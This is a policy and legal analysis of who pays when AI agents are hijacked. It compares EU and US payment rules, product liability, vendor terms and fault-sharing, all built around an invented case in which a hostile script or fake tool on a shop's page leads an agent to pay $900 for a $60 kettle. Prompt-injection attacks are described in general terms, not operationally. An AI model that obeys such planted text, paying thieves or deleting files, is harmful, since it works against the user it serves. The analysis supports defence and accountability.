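Lawmakers would need to be careful if they copied this order of payment for agents. Suppose the vendor pays first if it didn't check payments, and the shop pays second if it didn't screen reviews and scripts, whether or not that caused the theft. In the invented example, the vendor runs its check and 30 thefts remain, worth $27,000. The shop would then spend $15,000 on its precaution to avoid paying for them, even though the precaution prevents only $8,100 of theft. The total cost would be $53,900, compared with $47,000 without the shop's duty. Each duty therefore has to be worth its cost after everyone earlier in the order has met theirs.

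### Europe brings in online platforms

The European Union is close to adopting a Payment Services Regulation that would make banks refund victims of fake bank calls. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to none on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so probably not before late 2028.

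The Payments Association (2026), a trade body, cites a report in which European regulators counted €2.5 billion in fraudulent credit transfers and €2.2 billion in resulting losses.

Under the new rules, a bank must refund the full amount when a criminal posing as that bank manipulates a consumer into paying. The victim must tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or to explain its refusal in writing. It can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. Before refusing, it must ask for the customer's account of events, and it can't treat silence as proof of carelessness.

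The kettle thief posed as a shop's payment partner, so this refund wouldn't apply. Even a message faked to look like it came from the user's bank might not qualify, because it would have manipulated the agent and not the consumer. Two other parts of the regulation would be more useful. Banks must compare the payee's name with the account number before every credit transfer, and must refund the money if they get this check wrong. Customers will also be able to set a spending limit that the bank can't change on its own. If someone raises the limit by phone or app, the increase takes effect after four hours by default. A hijacked agent with access to the banking app therefore couldn't raise the limit and empty the account straight away, which would give the user time to notice.

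The regulation also reaches companies outside banking. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms* explains that an online platform will be liable to a bank that has refunded a customer if the platform was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Victims still deal with their bank, which is better able to pursue a large technology company than they are.

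For agents, a directory of tools is probably the closest equivalent to such a platform. A similar rule could make the directory repay the banks whose customers lost money if it ignored a report about a malicious tool. But the rule gives a platform no reason to look for malicious content before someone complains. It also wouldn't apply to the kettle shop, which didn't know that a thief had altered its advertising script.

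### Wire transfers in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the British refund, and it may not protect people even when a thief breaks into their account and wires the money out. New York's attorney general sued Citibank over such thefts in January 2024. The CFPB's *Banks' responsibility for scams* describes one alleged case in which a thief changed a woman's online banking password, moved her savings into her current account and wired away $40,000.

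The dispute is about which of two laws applies. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the source of Regulation E's caps, would require the bank to investigate and refund most of the loss. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* describes the alternative, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, under which the customer can bear the entire loss if the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith.

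The federal Act excludes certain transfers that banks make through wire networks, and Citibank argues that this exempts the whole transaction. New York argues that the exclusion covers only the transfer between banks, and not the separate steps in which the thief orders the payment and the bank reimburses itself from the customer's account. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Oetken (2025) found New York's reading the better one, noting that the law excludes a "transfer" and not a "wire transfer", and let the claim proceed.

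Federal courts in South Carolina and Colorado followed Oetken, but one in California declined to in March, according to Mondaq's *Does Regulation E Apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers* (2026). Citibank appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026) reported that the judges seemed responsive to the bank's arguments in April. Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) noted that they hadn't ruled by early May.

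New York's description of Citibank resembles Anderson's description of British banks. The state alleges that Citibank told victims to visit a branch and sign a notarised statement before it would investigate, which gave thieves hours or days to move the money. Citibank then allegedly used details from those statements to reject claims, often in letters of one or two sentences. One would expect this conduct from a bank that doesn't think it will have to pay. These are accusations, however, and Oetken had to assume they were true at that stage of the case.

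A hijacker could exploit this gap by having the agent wire the $900 through the bank's website. The user would then have to win the argument about this gap as well as the one about authorisation.

### Whether refunds make customers careless

Bankers have long worried that customers will stop being careful if someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. The evidence so far suggests this effect is small. Anderson cites an estimate that false claims about cash withdrawals cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year, which he calls minor abuse. British banks rejected about 3% of scam claims by value because the customer hadn't been cautious enough, and another 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam.

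These percentages reflect only what banks could establish, so they don't measure how careful customers were. Several banks told Frontier that the standard of caution was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been reckless, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. Practice also varied widely, with one company refusing over a quarter of claims for lack of caution and others refusing none.

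The larger problem is that most people didn't know about the refunds, so the policy couldn't have made them careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy, and only half of scam victims asked for their money back. The British results are good evidence against an immediate rise in recklessness, but they don't show how customers will behave once everyone expects a refund.

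If users of AI agents were promised refunds, the harm would depend on which precautions they dropped. In the invented example, reading every confirmation already takes more effort than it is worth, so it would do no harm if users stopped. Dropping a spending limit would be worse, because a limit is effective and takes little effort. Lawmakers could discourage this with an excess like Britain's £100, waived for users who keep a limit in place.

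Refunds could also make other companies careless. If the bank repays every hijacked user and can't recover the money, the agent vendor loses nothing when it omits its payment check. British banks make a similar complaint about social media and phone companies. About 69% of scams start on online platforms. These scams account for 30% of the losses, but the British rule doesn't make the platforms pay anything. The European rule on platforms partly addresses that complaint.

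### Whether banks respond by blocking payments

A bank that must refund fraud victims can protect itself by refusing risky payments. Frontier found that British banks added delays and questions, mostly for payments abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or suspected mule accounts. Since late October 2024, British law has also let banks hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have good reason to suspect fraud.

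Ordinary payments don't seem to have been disrupted much. Use of Faster Payments, the network that carries most British transfers, kept growing. One provider of services that start payments from customers' bank accounts thought extra approval screens were putting some people off, though the share of payments completed stayed broadly stable. Some companies worried that banks would eventually drop riskier customers. One year of data is too little to tell whether they will, and Frontier didn't estimate what the delays cost.

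This is only mildly reassuring for agents. A bank can't refuse all transfers without losing its customers, so it has to learn to tell good payments from bad ones. But payments by agents are still a small part of its business, and several large American banks already keep outside agents from moving money. For those banks, a duty to refund might reinforce that decision. Lawmakers who wanted banks to screen agents' payments rather than block them could combine the duty with a requirement to accept agents that meet a published security standard.

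The costs may also fall hardest on small companies. Most British firms' refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but one firm's rose by 2.6% of revenue. A new agent vendor with few users and little money could face a much larger increase after one successful attack.

### What agents lack

The card networks could move liability in 2015 because every participant had already agreed to their rules. Visa has contracts with the banks that issue cards and the banks that serve shops, and the shops' banks have contracts with the shops. Under the new rule, a shop could buy a new terminal, accept the risk or stop taking cards. Agent vendors and websites aren't joined by contracts like these, so a rule written by one side's trade association doesn't bind the other.

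Part of the chain does have common rules, because card payments go through a card network. The network could require the shop's bank and the card issuer to treat agent payments in a particular way, and could refuse agents whose vendors don't accept its terms. Its rules wouldn't cover bank transfers, which the thief can request instead, or data thefts that involve no payment. Browser makers could also require every site to protect its tools, but they have no established way to make a site compensate a user.

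The chip rule also worked because the facts were easy to establish. The terminal's record showed whether it had read a chip, so nobody had to prove who was careless. Agents would need a comparable record of the user's request and spending limit, and of what the shop's page offered. Google's payment protocol already keeps broadly similar records. A network could then put the loss on a vendor that sent a $900 payment without a matching instruction from the user. Such a test would be harder to write for a shop, because a page can contain a hostile script with no visible sign of it.

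A rule that names a particular technology could also be out of date before it took effect. Visa announced the American chip rule in 2011 but gave shops until 2015 and petrol stations until 2021. That delay was tolerable because the magnetic stripe hardly changed in that time, but attacks on agents change within months. The British approach of making companies pay for the loss and letting them choose their own precautions would stay relevant for longer.

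The British duty on receiving banks is the easiest part to reuse. The $900 has to arrive in an account, and the bank holding that account can look for signs of a money mule whether the thief deceived a person or an agent. The British banks that performed worst at this cut the fraud they received by at least half after they became liable for 50% of it. Extending the duty to payments by hijacked agents wouldn't require new contracts between vendors and websites, but it also wouldn't give either of them a reason to prevent the hijacking.

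## What software and product liability law adds

Product liability could give agent vendors a reason to prevent hijackings. It makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. American courts have rarely applied it to insecure software. The European Union will apply it to software from 9 December 2026, but only for certain kinds of loss.

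### Why software makers rarely pay

Software makers have mainly protected themselves with licence terms. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company used Timberline's program to calculate a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had given some other customers a fix. Washington's Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited compensation to what the customer had paid for the program.

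Bradbury (2024) points out in *Software Security Liability Regimes* that most people skip such licences. A customer who does read one usually can't change it. Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series on software liability, argues that users have such poor security habits that their demands won't lead companies to write better code. If that's right, competition won't make companies improve their code, and the licences prevent the courts from making them do it.

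American courts have also doubted whether software is a product at all. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as intended might be one. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide, but only about the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

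Strict product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, so a user who has lost only money faces the same economic loss rule as in a negligence claim. This is true even though an agent that pays the wrong person seems closer to a faulty machine than to a misleading book.

These obstacles help even companies whose software flaws do enormous damage. In 2023, criminals exploited a weakness in MOVEit, Progress Software's file transfer program, and stole data on tens of millions of people. Dark Reading's *Software Security* reported that Progress had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses, though it faced a class action and planned to claim on its $15 million insurance policy.

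### What agent vendors' terms say

Agent vendors have kept the traditional software disclaimers. Under Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms, customers use the service "solely at your own risk", and the disclaimer covers the actions Claude takes as well as the text it writes. OpenAI's standard consumer terms offer its services "as is" and cap its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's cap is similar but counts only six months of payments.

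For a kettle buyer who pays $20 a month, these limits come to $240 and $120. In the invented example, a $240 limit would lead the vendor to leave out its payment check, even if the vendor were strictly liable for every theft and every victim claimed. The check prevents 70 thefts a year, so it would save the vendor at most $16,800 in damages, but it would cost $20,000.

Consumer law overrides some of these terms. In the EU, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer, and a 2019 directive on digital content requires software to be as secure as consumers can reasonably expect. The directive's remedies are a repair, a lower price or the end of the contract. A partial refund of a $20 subscription wouldn't cover a $900 loss, so the user would also need to claim damages under national law.

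American consumers have less protection. Courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, and California doesn't let companies exclude liability for their own fraud or deliberate harm, but a missing payment check is not fraud or deliberate harm. A vendor with its own wallet may count as a financial institution under Regulation E, in which case it can't use a contractual limit to avoid a refund that the regulation requires.

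### Whether the agent's design is defective

A user who gets past these obstacles could argue that the agent's design is defective. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and whether leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Here the alternative is the same agent with a safeguard on payments, and that safeguard costs far less than the theft it prevents.

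This test weighs costs against benefits much as Hand's formula does, so an American design claim often resembles a negligence claim. The main difference in California is that, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm. That would help a user who has no access to the vendor's logs. A Californian user can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

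A design claim would be most useful when a hijacked agent does physical damage. If the agent unlocks a front door and a burglar takes the television, the owner has lost property and not just money. For the stolen $900, the user would probably do better under Regulation E.

### Who can be sued under the European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) confirms that software is a product, whether it runs on the user's device or is reached over the internet, and expressly mentions AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, describes Germany's version as the first thorough revision of the country's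 product liability law since 1989.

Agents already on the market stay under the old 1985 rules, but an update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new ones. If a vendor adds payments to a chat assistant and didn't foresee this change in its original risk assessment, the updated assistant may well count as a new product.

Only people, not companies, can claim. The kettle buyer could sue the agent vendor as the manufacturer. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer, so it can't redirect the buyer to whoever built the software.

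The model developer is also liable if its model is a defective component that made the agent defective. It has a defence if the vendor's design caused the defect. A developer could argue that its model was reasonably resistant to hostile text, and that the vendor made the agent dangerous by letting it send payments of any size. If both companies are liable, the user can claim from either.

If the vendor is outside the EU, the user can also sue the importer or the vendor's authorised representative. If there is nobody else in the EU to sue, a distributor becomes liable when it can't name a responsible company or its own supplier within a month of being asked. An app store might count as a distributor, which would give it a reason to know who is responsible for the agents it offers.

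The shop is harder to hold liable under the directive, which covers software as a product but doesn't cover services as such. A court might well treat a shop's checkout page as part of its retail service. The vendor doesn't become liable for a defect in the shop's tool merely because the vendor's agent can connect to the tool.

That changes if the vendor presents the tool as part of its own product. The directive gives the example of a smart television advertised as including a video app. The maker is liable for defects in the app even if the buyer has to download it from another company. By the same reasoning, a vendor that advertised "built-in checkout" at certain shops could be liable for those shops' tools, while a vendor whose agent came across them on its own would not.

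### When a hijackable agent is defective

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements and the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. The vendor therefore has to account for malicious tools, even when it isn't liable for the tools themselves. It also can't make a defective product safe by giving a general warning.

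Product liability covers a hijacking only if the agent was defective, which depends on what people can expect of it. In the invented example, 30 thefts a year get past the vendor's payment check. A court might decide that people can't expect an agent nobody can fool. An agent with a good check would then not be defective, and the 30 victims would bear their own losses, as they would under negligence. Or the court might decide that people can expect an agent never to pay $900 for a $60 kettle, which would be close to strict liability. Nicolas expects that courts will have to settle when a software fault justifies compensation.

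The vendor has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. This defence shouldn't help much with prompt injection, because security researchers discovered the flaw years ago, even though it may be impossible to remove completely.

A vendor that still controls its agent's software is also liable for defects that come from its updates, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety, even if the agent was safe when it went on sale. This rule suits agents well because attacks change within months. It gives a vendor that knows about a new attack and can block it from its own servers a reason to do so quickly.

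### Proof, attackers and careless users

Users have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence and can require that it be easy to understand. If the vendor refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

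The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as the directive's example of a glass bottle that explodes. A user could argue that an agent paying fifteen times the requested price is just as obvious a malfunction, while the vendor would reply that its agent worked normally and a criminal lied to it. If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the user need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Vendors can contest all of these presumptions.

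Under the EU directive, an attacker's part in the loss doesn't reduce the vendor's liability to the user if the agent was defective. The directive specifically mentions attackers who exploit a product's cybersecurity vulnerability. American vendors, however, can argue that the attacker was a superseding cause.

A court may reduce or reject a user's claim if the user's own carelessness, such as failing to install a security update, contributed to the damage. Approving an action without reading it might also count as carelessness, though less readily. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider foreseeable misuse, including mistakes caused by lack of concentration. A vendor that knows most people approve actions without reading them should foresee that they will continue to do so.

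A contract can't limit or exclude liability to the injured person under the directive, so the "as is" clause and the $240 limit would have no effect on such a claim.

### Stolen money and deleted photographs

These rules don't cover the kettle buyer's loss, though they would otherwise be a strong basis for the claim. The directive compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A purely financial loss isn't enough by itself for a claim. ActuIA reads the directive the same way, and notes that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login will bear such losses.

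The table applies the rules to several things a hijacked agent might do, assuming the agent was defective.

| What the agent does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends €900 to a thief | No | The loss is purely financial |
| Deletes family photographs that have no backup | Yes | It destroys personal data |
| Deletes photographs that the user can download again for free | Usually not | The user has no material loss |
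| Deletes photographs that the user also needs for work | No | The exclusion covers data with any professional use |
| Installs a driver that ruins a laptop used at home and at work | Yes | Only property used exclusively for work is excluded |
| Turns off a freezer and spoils the food | Yes | It damages property |
| Gives the user's home address to a stranger | No | The directive doesn't cover data leaks, though privacy law may |

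Lost data can be hard to distinguish from lost money. If a hijacked agent deletes the only copy of the key to a user's cryptocurrency account, the user has lost personal data. The directive covers all material losses that result from this, so the user could arguably claim the value of the coins. If the agent instead sends the coins to a thief, the loss is probably purely financial, and the user gets nothing under the directive.

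The directive therefore gives vendors a reason to stop an agent from deleting files but little reason to stop it from paying thieves. A vendor might require confirmation before every deletion but not before payments. European payment law fills part of this gap, but only if the payment counts as unauthorised or falls under a special refund rule.

Member states can't add stolen money to the directive's list because the directive sets a common level of protection that they may not exceed. Their other liability laws still apply, but these vary. French law generally compensates financial harm caused by carelessness. Germany's main negligence rule protects listed interests, such as health and property, and doesn't cover purely financial loss. The same careless vendor might therefore owe €900 to a user in Lyon and nothing to a user in Cologne who has no contract claim.

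### Europe's withdrawn directive and its security rules

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made national negligence claims easier to prove. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's behaviour, and order the companies behind high-risk systems to disclose evidence. National law would still have decided which kinds of damage could be compensated, so the directive could have helped French victims of theft more than German ones. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

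Incidents involving AI agents have revived the subject. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI system.

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of software and devices before anyone is harmed. Its main requirements, which include secure default settings and security updates, apply from December 2027. Regulators can fine companies that break these requirements, but the Act doesn't itself give victims compensation.

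Breach of a mandatory safety requirement could still help a victim in court. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks such a requirement and the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Suppose an agent ships with unrestricted permission to delete files, and a regulator finds that this breaks the rule on secure defaults. Someone who lost family photographs would then have a much easier case, but someone who lost €900 would still have no claim under the directive, even with proof of the breach.

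One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the vulnerability, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available.

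If authorities treat a successful prompt injection as an exploited vulnerability, these reports could supply some of the missing figures on how often agents are hijacked. But the reports go to public authorities, and a list of known attacks doesn't show how many users each one harmed.

### A minimum standard and a safe harbour

The United States came closest to a general software liability policy in 2023. In its National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration promised to work with Congress on "legislation establishing liability for software products and services", together with a safe harbour for companies that develop software securely. Responding to this commitment in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, Lipner (2024) agrees that users are badly placed to protect themselves. But he thinks lawsuits are the wrong remedy and would rather make companies disclose how they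 develop software, building on a 2021 order that set security requirements for the government's suppliers.

Congress never passed the promised law. Part of the difficulty is that every program has bugs, so a law has to say which ones are inexcusable. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), which surveys 123 articles, finds that proposals for liability often require both that the company failed to meet a standard for secure development and that the resulting software was insecure.

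In *Standards for Software Liability*, Jim Dempsey, a lecturer in law at Berkeley, proposes setting a minimum standard in specific rules and protecting companies that follow an approved development process. According to Livesay (2024), in *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*, regulators would base the minimum on flaws that attackers commonly exploit. A company would be liable if its product had one of these flaws, but it wouldn't be liable for a hard-to-find flaw if it had followed the approved process.

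Prompt injection fits this scheme awkwardly. Attackers use it routinely, which would suggest covering it in the minimum standard, but no vendor can eliminate it. A workable minimum would have to list precautions that vendors must take. It might require them to check each payment against the user's request and to limit spending by default.

On the invented figures, such a rule works as well as negligence against thieves who persuade the agent to overpay, at the same $47,000 total. The vendor also knows in advance what it must do, and nobody has to pay experts to argue over what that is.

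The rule works poorly once thieves switch to tool substitution, because the check then prevents only 10% of the thefts but the vendor keeps running it to stay protected. If the shop has no duty of its own, the total cost rises to $101,000, $11,000 more than if nobody took any precautions. A safe harbour for agents would therefore need frequent revision.

A safe harbour seems to be good at getting companies to comply. An article on Lawfare compares it to American copyright law, which protects online services from liability for users' infringing uploads if they follow set rules, such as removing material after a complaint. Nearly all services comply because they value the certainty. But a vendor could meet every listed requirement with a check that works poorly, so compliance wouldn't necessarily prevent theft.

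### Innovation and free software

Opponents of software liability worry most about its effect on new products. The R Street Institute's *Software liability* quotes a critic who fears that people would exploit an unclear law for money and sue good companies as readily as bad ones. This objection is stronger against a vague duty to be secure than against a short list of required precautions, because a company can check whether it has met the items on a list.

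The amount of liability may be a bigger problem than the uncertainty. Musser (2025) observes in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* that most American proposals focus on what should make a developer liable and neglect what happens afterwards. Every copy of an agent has the same weakness, so one attack can harm many users, whereas a careless driver usually hits one car. If an attack takes $900 from each of 100,000 users, the claims total $90 million, which would bankrupt most start-ups. That risk might deter some founders from launching useful agents, while others might launch carelessly built ones and rely on bankruptcy to limit what they pay.

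Liability could also drive away the volunteers who write the free software, including tools, that many commercial agents use. The 2023 strategy proposed holding the company that sells the finished product responsible, rather than the open-source developer of a component. The European Union's directive takes the same approach. A volunteer who shares a free tool outside any business isn't liable, but a vendor that builds the tool into a commercial agent is liable if the tool makes the agent defective.

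This division is sensible because the vendor chooses which components to use and can test them. But it leaves a gap when a user connects a volunteer's tool to the agent without the vendor's involvement. If the tool is malicious, its author has committed fraud but may be impossible to find. The user could then recover from the vendor only by showing that the agent should have resisted the tool.

### What an economic model predicts

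*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies: making the vendor pay for users' losses, making the vendor pay users' costs of installing security patches, and having the government set a security standard. In the model, users decide whether to buy the software and whether to patch it. Users who don't patch also put others at risk, because attacks spread through the network.

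In the short run, when a vendor can't change how secure its software is, making the vendor pay for losses doesn't improve welfare. Users who expect compensation have less reason to patch, much as bankers worry that refunds make customers careless. But unlike careless bank customers, users who don't patch also endanger other people.

In the long run, when the vendor can invest in security, the best policy depends on how common "zero-day" attacks (those that arrive before the vendor has released a patch) are. If they are rare, liability for losses still doesn't help, and a government standard can work better than either kind of liability. If they are common enough, liability for losses can increase both the vendor's investment and overall welfare. Paying part of users' patching costs works best when zero-day attacks are common and patching isn't too expensive.

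Agent hijacking looks more like the case with common zero-day attacks. A thief can write a message no one has seen before, and users have no patch to install against it. Many vendors also update their agents centrally, so compensation wouldn't discourage many users from patching. On this reading, the model offers some support for making vendors pay for losses.

The support is limited, because August and Tunca modelled ordinary software, where one vendor can fix the flaw. Their model includes no party like the kettle shop, whose page let the false tool in. It also assumes that the damages a vendor expects to pay influence its behaviour, and a $240 limit in the terms of service would remove much of that influence.

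### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would help the kettle buyer more than any of the European rules on defective products. The bill, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so the buyer could claim the stolen $900. It would also restrict developers' use of contracts to avoid liability. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable, for example if it substantially changed the system.

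The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and hasn't become law. If it did, users would still have to prove that the agent was defective or that someone breached a duty, so vendors wouldn't have to pay for every hijacking.

Newer proposals focus on people outside the contract. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help them sue AI developers. The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined in November, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it in *The strongest AI bills yet* as a discussion draft, so its sponsors are still inviting changes and haven't formally introduced it.

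The SAFE AI Act's rule could leave out the kettle buyer, because someone who signed up for the agent is a customer and perhaps not a "third party". The cousin who sent $300 after the hijacked agent's email would fit that term better. Developers might also argue that the payment doesn't count as unintended because the thief intended it. The drafters could avoid both disputes by stating whether the rule protects users and whether an action counts as unintended when an outsider caused it.

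The rule also makes developers liable. That works when one company both trains the model and sells the agent, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If a separate vendor built the agent, the developer would pay for thefts that the vendor could have prevented more cheaply, unless it could recover the money from the vendor. In the invented example, making the developer pay instead of the vendor raises the yearly total from $47,000 to $79,000.

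The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these proposals it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

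## Dividing the loss among several parties when the attacker cannot pay

More than one company may have been careless in the same theft. In the kettle case, the vendor didn't compare the $900 payment with the user's request, and the shop let an unchecked script run on its checkout page. The thief is more to blame than either company but can't be made to pay. States disagree about whether the careless companies or the victim should bear the thief's share of the loss.

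### Three ways to divide $900

Suppose a jury puts 50% of the fault on the fraudster, 40% on the vendor and 10% on the shop, and finds that the user did nothing wrong. (These percentages are invented, and the example assumes that the economic loss rule doesn't block the claim.)

Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the whole $900 from either company. The company that pays can then claim contribution, which makes the other company pay its part. If contribution follows fault, the vendor pays $720 and the shop $180, because the vendor was four times as much at fault. Some states have used equal shares instead. Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* explains that the "pro rata" shares in this model law are equal, regardless of what each defendant did. If a court also split the fraudster's part equally, the vendor and the shop would pay $450 each.

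Under several liability, each company pays only its own percentage. The vendor owes $360, the shop owes $90, and the user can claim the other $450 only from the fraudster, whom nobody can find. If the court leaves the fraudster out of the percentages, the vendor's share rises to 80% and the shop's to 20%, and together they owe the full $900.

| Rule | Vendor pays | Shop pays | User loses | User loses if the shop is bankrupt |
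|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, with contribution by fault | $720 | $180 | $0 | $0 |
| Several, counting the fraudster | $360 | $90 | $450 | $540 |
| Several, leaving the fraudster out | $720 | $180 | $0 | $180 |

*Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer last updated in June 2026, lists seven states with pure joint and several liability, 14 with pure several liability and 29 with a mixture. In many of the mixed states, a company owes the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a set level. *Joint and Several Liability*, by ATRA, a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, puts the level in Texas at 50%. It adds that defendants there can name an absent wrongdoer without bringing that person into the case. A Texas vendor would therefore name the fraudster to keep its own share at 40%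 instead of 80%, saving $360.

In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as stolen money, and severally liable for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. A Californian user who won a negligence claim could therefore collect the $900 from either company.

The seven states with pure joint liability include the four that still generally bar a careless user's claim. In those four, a careful user can collect the whole loss from one company, while a slightly careless user may collect nothing. Alabama, one of the four, also generally forbids contribution between wrongdoers, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer. If an Alabama user sues only the vendor, the vendor pays $900 and the shop pays nothing, so how much the shop pays for its carelessness depends on whom the user sues.

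### When a company's job was to stop the crime

Several liability can weaken a duty to guard against criminals, because the more wicked the criminal, the more fault a jury will assign to him and the less the careless company owes for letting the crime happen. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) describes a Nebraska case in which two men murdered Teena Brandon days after Brandon had reported them to the county sheriff for rape. The sheriff's office had done nothing to protect Brandon. The trial court assigned 85% of the main part of the damages to the murderers, which cut the county's bill from about $86,000 to about $17,000. Nebraska's Supreme Court reversed, holding that state law didn't allow comparing careless wrongs with deliberate ones.

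The American Law Institute addressed the problem in section 14 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability, published in 2000. Under that section, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's share. If section 14 applied to both companies in the kettle case, the user could collect up to $810 from the vendor or up to $540 from the shop, but no more than $900 in total. If the shop were bankrupt, the user would lose $90, compared with $540 under ordinary several liability.

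States have split over this idea. An Indiana appeals court adopted section 14 in a case about a murdered motel guest (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2012), but the state Supreme Court rejected it a year later (*Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, Indiana Office of Court Services, 2013). Indiana's statute requires juries to consider the fault of everyone who contributed, including deliberate wrongdoers who aren't in court. It also gives defendants no right of contribution, and the judges thought it would be incongruous to make the motel owner pay the murderer's share with no way to recover it. They regarded the end of joint liability as a fair trade because the same statute had stopped a victim's own carelessness from barring the claim.

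The Indiana judges still allowed juries to put more fault on the careless owner than on the criminal, for example because the crime couldn't have happened if the owner had kept the criminal out. Courts in Florida, Kansas and Tennessee went further and refused to let careless defendants reduce their liability by pointing to a crime they should have prevented. Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota have sided with Indiana.

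Section 14 might not cover every careless vendor, because it requires a failure to guard against the specific risk of a deliberate wrong. Bublick discusses the Restatement's example of a driver who deliberately rams a car whose faulty airbag doesn't inflate. The carmaker can deduct the attacker's share from what it owes, since airbags protect people in crashes generally. A vendor that left out a filter for hostile text has failed to guard against attackers. But a vendor that offered no spending cap could argue that caps guard against every kind of overspending, including honest mistakes, so theft was only part of a general risk.

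Bublick objects that this gives the carmaker a windfall, because it would have owed everything if the same car had slid on ice into a tree. The missing spending cap leads to the same problem. If the agent orders fifteen kettles by mistake and the shop won't take them back, the vendor is the only party at fault and owes the full $900, but if a thief takes $900 through the same gap, the vendor may owe only $360.

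The Restatement also leaves some claims for purely financial loss outside its general rules for dividing fault, because special policy reasons may apply to them. A court could still apply section 14 by analogy to the stolen $900, but the section would fit better if the hijacked agent had damaged property, for example by turning off a freezer and spoiling the food.

### Europe's rule for several liable businesses

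The EU's product liability directive makes businesses that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable to the victim. Suppose a hijacked agent deletes family photographs that cost €900 to restore, and the fault lies partly in a file tool that the vendor built into the agent. The user can claim the whole €900 from either the vendor or the toolmaker. Whoever pays can seek a share from the other under national law.

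The directive makes an exception for small software companies. If a vendor agrees in its contract with a small toolmaker not to pass such claims on, it loses the right to do so under the directive. The Council of the European Union (2024) explains in the preamble that small firms need room to innovate and that the maker of the finished product is liable for its components anyway. The agreement doesn't bind the victim, who can still sue the toolmaker. In practice most victims will sue the vendor, whose name they know, so a toolmaker with such a contract will seldom pay for its own mistakes. The vendor then has to choose and test its tools carefully, which it can do more easily than a user.

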